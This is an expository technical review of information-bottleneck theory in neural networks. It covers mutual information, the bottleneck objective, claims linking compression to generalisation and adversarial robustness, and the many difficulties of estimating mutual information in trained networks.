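# Information-bottleneck measures as predictors of generalisation and adversarial robustness in neural networks

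## The information bottleneck, test error and adversarial examples

The information bottleneck is a method for compressing one variable while keeping the information it contains about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) illustrates this with speech. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound recording but keeps all the information about which words the speaker said. In this example, the recording is the variable to compress, and the words are the variable that defines which information is relevant.

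Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks, which pass an input through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers (its activations) from those of the layer before. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs must keep whatever separates cats from dogs but can discard the rest, such as the wallpaper behind the animal. This led to claims that networks that discard more information about their input make fewer errors on new data and are harder to fool with small malicious changes to the input.

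### Entropy, mutual information and data processing

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy in bits is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is seldom a surprise. A variable with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin the value down. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, for someone who knows B. Mutual information is the difference:

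I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The mutual information between A and B is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Knowing A reduces uncertainty about B by the same amount, and the mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Some papers, including *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (Kirsch, Lyle and Gal, 2020), use natural logarithms instead of base 2 and so measure it in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

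For a classification network, X is the input, Y its true label and Z the representation, meaning the activations of some chosen layer. The encoder is the part of the network that maps X to Z. A trained encoder computes Z from X without access to Y, so the data processing inequality gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), meaning that Z cannot contain more information about Y than X does. It also gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied the data processing inequality layer by layer, showing that later layers cannot recover label information that an earlier layer has lost.

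These formulas are easy to evaluate when every variable has a few discrete values, but harder to evaluate for real networks. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that I(X;Z) can be infinite in a network without randomness.

### The bottleneck objective

A good representation, on this view, has high label information I(Y;Z) and low input information I(X;Z). The objective combines the two:

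maximise I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

The number β ≥ 0 sets how many bits of label information one bit of input information must provide to be worth keeping.

Papers differ on which term β multiplies. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues used the form above in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which turned the objective into a practical training loss. Tishby and colleagues had earlier minimised I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), with β on the label term. The two forms describe the same trade-off, but β in one is 1/β in the other, so a value of 0.01 under the first convention corresponds to 100 under the second. A large β therefore means heavy compression under the first and almost none under the second. Both conventions are still in use. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) puts β on the input term and *Concepts' Information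 Bottleneck Models* (2026) puts it on the label term, so comparing values of β across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

The information bottleneck objective relaxes an older idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. A summary Z of X is sufficient for Y if it keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). A copy of the whole input meets this condition, so statisticians also require the summary to be minimal. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes this as grouping the values of X into as few sets as possible without losing information about Y. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, so the bottleneck allows the encoder to be random and to give up some label information for a shorter description.

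One identity does much of the work in the later literature. Because Z depends on Y only through X, the chain rule of mutual information splits the input information into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first part is label information. The second is the information about the input that the representation still provides once the label is known, such as which cat is in the picture or where it is sitting. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues call this superfluous information in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023). Kirsch and colleagues call it redundant information, and they warn that "residual information" has meant this in one paper and I(X;Y|Z), the label information that the representation misses, in another.

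The split matters because superfluous information can be reduced to zero without losing information about the label, whereas input information cannot. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) sets the target at the point where I(X;Y), I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) are all equal, so that the representation Z holds all the information that the input X carries about the label Y and nothing else.

### Eight inputs and four encoders

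Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, with inputs 1 to 4 in class A and inputs 5 to 8 in class B. The input X then has 3 bits of entropy and the label has 1. If the encoder is deterministic, X determines its output Z, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) also use this shortcut on real networks in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*.

| Encoder | Input information | Label information | Superfluous information |
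|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: each input keeps its own code | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Pairs within a class: {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Label only: {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pairs across classes: {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,7}, {4,8} | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The identity encoder, the within-class pairs and the label encoder all allow perfect classification. They differ only in how much information they keep beyond the label, and the label encoder keeps none. Pairing inputs across classes compresses exactly as much as pairing them within classes, but it makes the representation useless for classification because each code then stands for one input from each class. A low I(X;Z) is therefore not enough to make a representation good, since its quality depends on which information the encoder discards.

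With β = 0.1, the four encoders score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.2 on the objective, so the label encoder is best. An encoder that maps every input to the same code scores 0 for every β, and it beats all the others once β exceeds 1. This holds in general because, by the data processing inequality, a code contains at least as much information about the input as about the label, so no encoder can score above 0 when β exceeds 1.

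### Test error, the generalisation gap and robust accuracy

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, and it can also be defined using a loss instead of an error rate. A network with 2% training error and 7% test error has a gap of 5 percentage points.

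A network can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. For example, one that guesses at random between two balanced classes is wrong about half the time on both training and test data, so its gap is close to zero. Information-bottleneck studies sometimes report the gap and sometimes test accuracy, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. The changes were hardly visible, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% classified correctly, while optimised changes with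 about one sixteenth of that standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

Measuring this requires specifying which changes count. A common rule for small colour images lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of examples that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. The top entry in the paper's leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56%.

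The "at most" is there because nobody can check every allowed change to an input for a large network, so researchers run attacks instead. Any adversarial example an attack finds is a real failure, but a weak attack can miss others. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how close it comes depends on the attack.

### The two claims

Tishby and Zaslavsky stated the first claim strongly: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." Their argument treats the representation as a set of cells into which the inputs fall. A representation with I(X;Z) bits effectively uses about 2^I(X;Z) cells, and a learner has to estimate the label for each from its training examples. With 1,000 training examples, a 20-bit representation has about a million cells, nearly all of them empty, while a 5-bit representation has 32 cells with about 31 examples each. Having fewer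 cells makes the estimates more reliable, which narrows the gap between the label information measured on the training set and the true amount.

The second claim, about adversarial examples, rests on looser reasoning. Alemi and colleagues trained encoders that map an input to a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and they suggested that a small, idiosyncratic change to the input would have difficulty passing through this bottleneck. Fischer starts from the idea that images contain robust features, which survive small changes, and non-robust features, which help to predict the label but which a tiny change can reverse. If compression scales each feature down to its real importance for the label, an attacker has to alter a non-robust feature much more to change the prediction, perhaps by more than the attack is allowed.

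Fischer presented this as a hypothesis to test by experiment, without a theorem. The caution was reasonable, because mutual information is an average over the inputs that normally occur, while robust accuracy concerns the worst input that an attacker can construct. Nothing in the table of eight inputs depends on how close together the inputs lie. Yet both claims now appear as accepted background. For example, *IBNorm* (2025), which proposes a new way of normalising activations, introduces its method by stating that compression improves both generalisation and robustness.

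### Information in the representation and information in the weights

A network can hold information in its activations and in its weights, and the claims above often don't distinguish the two. Input information is how much the activations Z of a trained network reveal about a fresh input X. Encoder information, I(encoder;S), is how much the trained encoder's weights depend on the particular training set S that produced them.

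Suppose the training set in the eight-input example contains only inputs 1, 2, 5 and 6. A network memorises these four and gets the rest wrong, so its encoder outputs "A" for 1, 2, 7 and 8 and "B" for 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its input information is 1 bit, the same as that of the perfect label encoder. Its training error is zero, but its error over all eight inputs is 50%. Input, label and superfluous information measured on the four training inputs alone would be identical for the memoriser and the perfect encoder. The two differ in how they came about, because another training sample would have given the memoriser a different lookup table.

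An untrained network with random weights may preserve its input almost entirely, but its encoder information is zero because its weights do not depend on any data.

Kawaguchi and colleagues centre their theory on whether the encoder depends on the training set. The cell-counting argument works if the encoder was fixed before the training set was drawn, as when layers trained on other data are reused. When the same examples also train the encoder, input information alone no longer limits the gap, because the encoder's parameters can overfit while its output stays compressed. Their bound for that case adds encoder information to superfluous information. Fischer hypothesises that models retain too much information "about the training data", but the penalty built on this hypothesis applies to what Z reveals about each input.

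### Bounds, correlations and interventions

Under a proved bound, the generalisation gap is, with high probability over the draw of the training set, no larger than some expression that contains the information. For a fixed encoder and n training examples, Kawaguchi and colleagues' expression grows roughly as the square root of (I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n. Such a theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can match. But the bound is only an upper limit, so lowering it does not necessarily reduce the gap, and a network with a great deal of superfluous information may still have a tiny gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control the error.

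In correlation studies, researchers train many networks with different settings, measure the information in each, and check whether the more compressed ones perform better. Kawaguchi and colleagues did this with 540 image classifiers and found that more compressed networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with binary activations, for which the information is finite and, in small enough layers, can be estimated reliably. They found no consistent link between compression and accuracy; the relationship changed with the task, the architecture and the strength of the regularisation. This does not directly contradict the first study, which correlated information with the generalisation gap rather than accuracy.

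Even a strong correlation between compression and generalisation doesn't show that one causes the other. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, often increased compression in Nothnagel and Geiger's networks, and it can reduce overfitting by itself, so compression and generalisation could rise together without either causing the other. Correlations also depend on which networks are compared. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared input information with how tightly the representations of each class cluster, across about 500 models. The usual correlation changed sign under certain training settings, and they conjecture that generalisation may be the hidden variable behind both. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes in its review of the subject that there are counterexamples to a simple causal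 link, since some networks generalise well without visible compression and others compress but generalise badly.

An intervention deliberately changes the information. Alemi and colleagues added a bottleneck penalty to the training loss, varied β, and compared the results with those of similar networks trained without it. Because the experimenter sets the penalty, a difference in test error or robust accuracy is an effect of the training method, provided the comparison is fair. It is harder to show that the lower information caused the difference, because the two best-known penalties of this type, the variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), also add random noise to the representation, and noise can regularise a network on its own. Kirsch and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it remained unclear whether the gains came from the bottleneck principle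 or an unrelated mechanism. A convincing intervention would need a control with the same noise and no penalty, plus a measurement showing that the information fell.

The noise also makes standard adversarial attacks much less effective, which is why Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers from their benchmark. A network trained with a bottleneck penalty can therefore score well under a standard attack and still be easy to fool.

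## How mutual information is defined and estimated in a trained network

With eight inputs and four encoders, we can compute I(X;Z) by counting codes. But a layer of a real network outputs many real numbers, and the unmodified definition then gives the same value for almost every choice of weights. Published measurements of input information in ordinary networks therefore use a modified definition that depends on a quantity the researcher chooses, such as the width of a bin or the amount of added noise.

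### Infinite or constant

If the input X completely determines a neuron's continuous output Z, the mutual information I(X;Z) is infinite, because anyone who knows X knows every decimal digit of Z. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 1, its first three decimals contain about 10 bits, its first six contain about 20, and the total grows without limit as more digits are included. In the formula I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), H(Z) is therefore infinite and H(Z|X) is zero. Narrowing the layer doesn't make the mutual information finite. A single neuron connected to a thousand pixels loses most of the image, but X still determines all of the infinitely many digits of its output.

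Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights under two conditions. The input distribution must have a continuous part with a well-behaved density. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must either have a continuous, strictly positive derivative, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or stretch and shrink distances only within fixed factors, as the leaky ReLU does. The theorem also covers layers wider than the input.

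Experiments use a finite dataset, so X is one of N stored inputs and has an entropy of log₂ N bits if all are equally likely. With a strictly increasing activation function, two distinct inputs can share a representation only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which randomly initialised weights practically never do. Each input therefore has its own representation Z, and I(X;Z) equals log₂ N in every layer, however the weights change. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) uses 4,096 inputs in its main example, so I(X;Z) stays at 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that the label information, I(Y;Z), is also constant, at I(X;Y).

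Computers round numbers, so the true mutual information is finite in principle. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and found almost no loss of information from layer to layer.

The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it can merge different inputs into one output. Suppose four equally likely inputs give a neuron the weighted sums −2, −1, 1 and 2. The ReLU outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2, which carry 1.5 bits of information about the input. Adding a constant (a bias) of up to 1 to all four sums leaves the two lowest outputs at zero and the information at 1.5 bits. Just above 1, the second input gets a distinct output and the information jumps to 2 bits. Amjad and Geiger show that, on finite data, the information changes only when inputs merge or separate. It is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost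 everywhere and the gradient-based methods that train networks cannot use it.

When inputs are continuous, the mutual information between the input and a ReLU layer's output is finite only if the output takes discrete values, without varying continuously over any set of inputs that has positive probability. This can happen when the inputs fall into disconnected groups and the layer is constant on each.

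### When the input determines the label

In most classification datasets each input has one correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that this causes three further problems, which would remain even if every information value were finite and known exactly.

When Y is a function of X, varying β in the bottleneck objective does not trace out the intended range of trade-offs. In the eight-input example, the label encoder scores 1 − β, the within-class pairs 1 − 2β and the identity 1 − 3β, so the label encoder is best for every β strictly between 0 and 1. The best achievable label information rises in a straight line with input information up to H(Y) and is flat after that, so the optimum is at the corner for all those values of β. Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed squaring the penalty,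 maximising I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)². In the example, the optimum then has half a bit each of input and label information at β = 1, and a quarter of a bit of each at β = 2.

These intermediate optima may be of no interest. An encoder that outputs the label half the time and a blank otherwise also has half a bit of input information and half a bit of label information, so it is optimal even though it has grouped nothing in a meaningful way. Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network with the squared penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As β grew, the network compressed the digits into ten, six, three and finally one cluster, but the groupings were arbitrary. One run with three clusters put 1 and 7 each in its own cluster and all other digits in the third, and repeating the run gave different groups.

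The third problem is that if a network classifies every training example correctly, its layers can differ only in input information when measured on those examples. The last layer contains all H(Y) bits of label information, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. Superfluous information then equals input information minus the constant H(Y), so the two measures rank such networks identically on the training data. All three problems persist approximately when a small share of the labels is ambiguous.

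### What bins and noise measure

The most common way to get a finite, changing estimate of mutual information is to divide the range of each activation into bins and treat activations in the same bin as equal. Suppose four equally likely inputs give the activations 0.11, 0.14, 0.52 and 0.95.

| Bin width | Groups of activations | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {0.11, 0.14}, {0.52, 0.95} | 1 bit |
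| 0.1 | {0.11, 0.14}, {0.52}, {0.95} | 1.5 bits |
| 0.02 | {0.11}, {0.14}, {0.52}, {0.95} | 2 bits |

No row is usefully closer to the truth than another. The binned value approaches the true one as the bins shrink, but the true value is an uninformative constant, here 2 bits. With 10,000 distinct inputs, the binned estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the network does. In wide layers it reaches this limit at once. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each activation of a convolutional network into two bins, negative and positive, and the binned information of 10,000 MNIST images stayed at about 13.3 bits in every layer and epoch (one pass through the training data). Even with two bins per activation, a layer with 128 activations has 2¹²⁸ possible codes, so the images almost never share one.

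Adding random noise to the activations also makes the information finite, because the noise obscures the later digits, but the result then depends on the scale of the noise. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the same four activations leaves them distinguishable, and the information is 2 bits. At 0.03, the two lowest activations overlap heavily and the information is about 1.6 bits. At 0.3, it is under 0.6 bits.

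Noise can even reverse a trend. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one tanh neuron to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1, and it learned the task in the same way with little noise and with more. With little noise, the mutual information first rose as the four outputs moved apart, then fell as the outputs of the three inputs in the same class merged near −1. With more noise, those three outputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose as the classes separated.

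Most studies add noise only for the measurement, so the network's later layers still receive the fine numerical detail that the analysis discards. Goldfeld and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to the hidden layers during both training and use. The input information is then a property of the network itself, and the data processing inequality holds from layer to layer. The added noise changes the network, though not by much if the noise is small. On MNIST, their networks made 50 errors without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

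### Binning, kernel density and nearest neighbours

Binning takes a layer's activations on N inputs, replaces each activation with a bin number, and computes the entropy of the resulting vectors by counting. For a deterministic encoder, that entropy is the binned input information. The estimate depends on the bins' boundaries and range as well as their width. Activations of 0.199 and 0.201 may fall in different bins while 0.201 and 0.299 share one. Lorenzen and colleagues used 30, 100 and 256 bins and found that the estimates changed qualitatively. With 30 bins in a ReLU network, the estimated label information rose from one layer to a later one, which the data processing inequality rules out.

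The range covered by the bins is hard to set for activation functions without an upper limit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation could differ by two orders of magnitude between layers and epochs of one ReLU network. If the largest value in the whole run sets the range, a layer with small activations can fall entirely into the lowest bin and appear to contain no information. They instead choose new boundaries for each layer and epoch, so that every bin holds the same number of distinct activation values. This removes the dependence on scale, but because the boundaries change between epochs, a change in the estimate can come from them as well as from the network.

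Kernel density estimation starts from the same activations and a noise variance. It places a Gaussian of that variance on each activation vector, estimates the entropy of the resulting mixture, and subtracts the entropy of the noise:

I(X;Z+ε) = h(Z+ε) − h(ε),

where ε is the noise and h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. The calculation is smoother than binning because it uses the distances between activations instead of their positions relative to boundaries. With fixed noise, however, it depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it raises the estimate, because the activations are now ten times further apart relative to the noise.

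Chelombiev and colleagues scaled the noise variance by the layer's largest activation in each epoch. For one ReLU network, the fixed-noise estimate showed no compression in the hidden layers, while the adaptive estimate showed compression in two of them. This difference matters for the dispute over compression during training. A weakness of adaptive noise is that one outlying activation sets the noise level for the whole layer.

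Nearest-neighbour estimators take pairs of samples (x, z) and estimate density from the distances between them, with closer neighbours indicating higher density. The best-known one, KSG, finds the distance from each pair to its k-th nearest neighbour in the combined space of x and z, then counts how many points lie within that distance in x alone and in z alone. The variables share a lot of information if the points that are close in x are also close in z, and are nearly independent if many points are close in each variable alone but few are close in both.

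These estimators need little computation and no training, but the number of samples they require grows exponentially with the dimension because points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart. They also return a finite number for a deterministic network whose true mutual information is infinite. Amjad and Geiger remark that such an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information.

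Goldfeld and colleagues built an estimator for their noisy networks that uses their exact knowledge of the noise. It passes the inputs through the network many times, builds Gaussian mixtures from the results, and has a proven error bound. For the networks in their main experiment, whose hidden layers have at most ten neurons, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) requires 4 billion samples. They found that 4 million were enough in practice, since adding more did not change the estimates, but the guarantee does not apply with so few samples.

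### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

Some studies of larger networks avoid estimating densities altogether. They take the activations of N examples and a kernel, a function that gives 1 for identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel values for all pairs form an N-by-N matrix. Dividing it by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N add up to 1, so they can play the part of probabilities in Rényi's formula for entropy:

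S_α = log₂(Σ λᵢ^α) / (1 − α),

where α is a positive number other than 1, and Shannon's formula is the limit as α approaches 1. Multiplying the kernel matrices of X and Z entry by entry and rescaling the product gives a joint entropy. The estimate of mutual information is the entropy of X plus that of Z minus the joint entropy.

The method works directly on samples and never needs a density in hundreds of dimensions. But its result depends on the kernel's width, just as a binned estimate depends on the width of the bins. With a very wide kernel, all entries of the matrix are close to 1, all but one of the eigenvalues are close to zero, and so is the entropy. With a very narrow one, every eigenvalue is close to 1/N and the entropy is close to log₂ N. The choice of width can therefore put the estimate anywhere between zero and log₂ N. The estimate also measures a different quantity from Shannon's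 mutual information, so a theorem about I(X;Z) does not automatically apply to it.

### Neural estimators and the limit on certified lower bounds

Neural estimators turn the problem into one of telling real pairs from false ones. MINE trains an extra network, the critic, which takes an input x and a representation z and outputs a score T(x,z). Real pairs consist of an input and its own representation, and false pairs combine an input with the representation of another. For any critic,

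I(X;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − log E_false[e^T],

where each E is an average over one kind of pair. Training the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible pushes it up towards the true value. InfoNCE uses batches of K real pairs. The critic scores all K² combinations, and the estimate reflects how well it picks out each input's own representation among the K candidates. Since perfect success is the most that it can achieve, the estimate never exceeds log K, which for batches of 256 is 8 bits.

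MINE's formula has no such ceiling, but rare false pairs with high scores can dominate the average of exponentials, so its estimates fluctuate and may grow without limit during training. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) addresses this growth with an early-stopping rule, which it combines with a noisy, regularised critic and repeated estimation on subsamples of different sizes to expose bias and give error bars. The protocol gave nearly exact results up to about 10 bits, even with no more samples than dimensions. It depends on the data having an underlying low-dimensional structure, without which the number of samples needed may be impractically large.

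A lower bound on mutual information can show that a representation holds at least a certain number of bits. It cannot establish compression, because a low estimate may only mean that the critic was too weak to detect the rest of the information.

McAllester and Stratos proved that high values of mutual information cannot be certified from a limited number of samples. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem as follows. If a lower bound computed from N samples holds with high confidence for every distribution, it cannot exceed a constant times log N.

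An example with 10,000 samples shows why. A researcher could draw a pool of a billion pairs from the true distribution, then sample 10,000 pairs from the pool with replacement. The sample has about a 95% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it looks exactly like 10,000 draws from the true distribution. But the pool has only a billion equally likely pairs, so its mutual information is at most log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. A method that certified 50 bits from the true samples would also certify 50 bits from the pool, and would be wrong. Raising this 30-bit limit by 10 bits takes about 32 times as many samples. A 28-by-28 greyscale image takes 6,272 bits to store uncompressed, so an encoder could easily keep more information about it than anyone can certify in this way.

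The theorem does not rule out estimates that rely on assumptions, such as a known noise distribution or low-dimensional structure. These estimates can be accurate when the mutual information is high, but only as far as the assumptions hold.

### Variational upper bounds and sliced mutual information

A bound from above fits claims about compression better. When the encoder adds noise from a known distribution, p(z|x) has an explicit formula and only p(z), the average over all inputs, is hard to compute. A variational upper bound replaces p(z) with a simpler distribution r(z) and computes

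E_x[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is never negative. Alemi and colleagues used this bound as the penalty in VIB.

The last term is the bound's error, and it can be large. Suppose the encoder outputs a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 3 for every input, and r is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 0. The representation contains no information about the input, yet the bound is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. If training then moves the encoder's mean to 0, the bound falls to 0 while the information stays at zero. Fitting r to the data reduces this error but eliminates it only if r can match p(z) exactly. For a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs, the bound is correctly infinite.

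Sliced mutual information avoids high-dimensional estimation by using one-dimensional projections of X and Z. The estimator projects samples of each variable onto a random direction in its space, then estimates the mutual information between the two resulting numbers with a method that works well in low dimensions, such as nearest neighbours. It averages these estimates over many pairs of directions.

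This average, too, is a different quantity from mutual information. Suppose one activation in a hundred carries information about the input and the other 99 are random noise of the same size. A random projection mixes all hundred, so the sliced value is small. Multiplying the informative activation by 1,000 adds no information, but it makes that activation dominate nearly every projection, so the sliced value rises sharply. Whether this sensitivity to scale is a flaw depends on the purpose, because a large activation may also be easier for a later layer to use.

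### Exact values in quantised networks and estimates after lossy compression

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimation by changing the network. They rounded each activation to one of 256 values (8 bits) in every forward pass during training, so the next layer receives the rounded values. Z then takes finitely many values, and counting how often each one occurs across the dataset gives I(X;Z) exactly. The calculation resembles binning, but binning rounds the activations only for the measurement.

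The values are exact only for the dataset, and they are informative only for small layers. Ten activations with 256 values each allow 2⁸⁰ codes, so thousands of inputs rarely share the same code. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues obtained informative values by using a layer of only two neurons, which limited the network's accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but their information was at its maximum in all but the last layer. They concluded that the exact analysis is a limited tool for deep learning.

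Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, compressed the data before estimating mutual information. This compression is a step in the measurement, not a behaviour of the network. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a short code, reduces each image to a few numbers. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, does the same for the activations. A nearest-neighbour estimator is then applied to the short codes. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface and the code preserves every position on it, compression leaves the mutual information unchanged.

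Butakov and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 artificial images of rectangles and blobs, generated from a few hidden numbers so that the mutual information was known. The method was accurate on these images, while the classical estimators failed completely without compression. On MNIST they reduced both the images and the activations to four numbers. Earlier research estimated the intrinsic dimension of the digit images at about 12 or 13, so the compression probably lost some information.

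They also proved that, for any amount of mutual information between two variables, there are cases in which the linear code with the smallest reconstruction error preserves none of it. Suppose an input has two features, one that varies by tens of units and is unrelated to the label, and one that is +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. A one-number code that minimises squared error keeps the first feature and discards the second, which carries all the information about the label. The discarded feature is non-robust in Fischer's sense, so an estimate made after lossy compression is liable to miss the information that matters most for robustness.

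### How large the errors are

Foresti and colleagues tested the main families of estimators in 2026 on data with known mutual information. In one test, they paired real images that shared only their class. With ten equally frequent classes, the two images have log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of mutual information. In a second test, the two images shared information through their brightness. The table gives absolute errors in nats at the highest true value in each test. MINDE-C trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to predict how to remove noise from one variable with and without the other as input. It then sums the squared difference between the two predictions over all noise levels.

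| Estimator | Raw MNIST, shared class (true value 2.3) | Raw MNIST, shared brightness (5) | CIFAR-10 features, 16 numbers (2.3) | CIFAR-10 features, 512 numbers (2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG (nearest neighbours) | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| Weighted nearest neighbours | too slow | too slow | 2.30 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| NWJ variant of MINE | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
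| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C (diffusion) | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | unstable |

The contrast between raw images and features is the most useful result for studies of networks. On raw MNIST images, MINE missed nearly half of the 5 nats in the brightness test. It was almost exact on features that a separate trained network had extracted from CIFAR-10 images, but the information shared by those pairs was the class, which the feature extractor had learned to make easy to read. Low errors there are weak evidence that an estimate of I(X;Z) is accurate, because most of I(X;Z) may concern details unrelated to the class. On the 16-number features, the weighted nearest-neighbour estimator's error equalled the true value at every level tested, the same error as an estimator that always returned zero.

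Estimators can also be inaccurate on small problems. With one-dimensional variables, 10,000 samples and true values of up to 10 nats, InfoNCE was off by about 1.1 nats on average across the artificial distributions. Averaged over dimensions and true values, the KSG estimator's error on correlated Gaussian variables grew from 1.8 to 2.85 nats as the number of neighbours rose from 1 to 20. No estimator was best throughout. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions, diffusion-based methods were better when mutual information was high but needed more samples, and MINE and related estimators did well on compact features.

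Limited numerical precision can cause errors in mutual information estimates, separately from sampling. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²) nats. This is 6.56 nats at ρ = 0.999999 and infinite at ρ = 1, so an error in ρ of one part in a million, roughly the precision of the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, can change the result by an arbitrarily large amount. Foresti and colleagues saw estimates level off at around 6.56 nats even on simple distributions.

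Estimation errors can distort comparisons between networks because they depend on the shape of the data, which changes from network to network. In one test, Foresti and colleagues kept the dependence between two 64-dimensional variables fixed, at 128 nats of mutual information, and changed only the distribution of each variable on its own. MINDE-C estimated about 100 nats when the individual variables were Gaussian and 50 when they were uniform.

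### Relabelling the codes

Mutual information does not change under invertible transformations. If g is invertible, then I(X;g(Z)) = I(X;Z) and I(Y;g(Z)) = I(Y;Z), because Z can be recovered from g(Z). This is much of the appeal of mutual information as a measure, since its value doesn't depend on units or on the order in which a layer lists its neurons. For the same reason, it does not reflect how hard the representation is to use. Encrypting the activations with a fixed key leaves both information values unchanged, but no ordinary final layer could read the label from the result.

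Amjad and Geiger constructed pairs of networks to show that mutual information does not measure how easily the class can be read from a representation. In one pair, the inputs come in four groups that alternate between two classes. The first network places the classes on opposite sides of a threshold, while the second leaves them interleaved, so separating them takes a more complicated rule. Both representations have the same mutual information with the input and with the label, so the bottleneck objective cannot rank one above the other.

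Another pair of networks differs in robustness to small changes in the input. Each input has two coordinates. In the first class, the first coordinate lies between 0 and 0.5 and the second is close to 0. In the second class, the first is close to 0 and the second lies between 0.5 and 1. One network adds the coordinates and compares the sum with 0.5. The other uses only the second coordinate and compares it with 0.25. Amjad and Geiger treat the two networks as equal on both information terms. But the input (0.48, 0) belongs to the first class, and raising its second coordinate by 0.05 gives a sum of 0.53, which the first network assigns to the wrong class. The second network would misclassify this input only if the second coordinate rose by more than 0.25.

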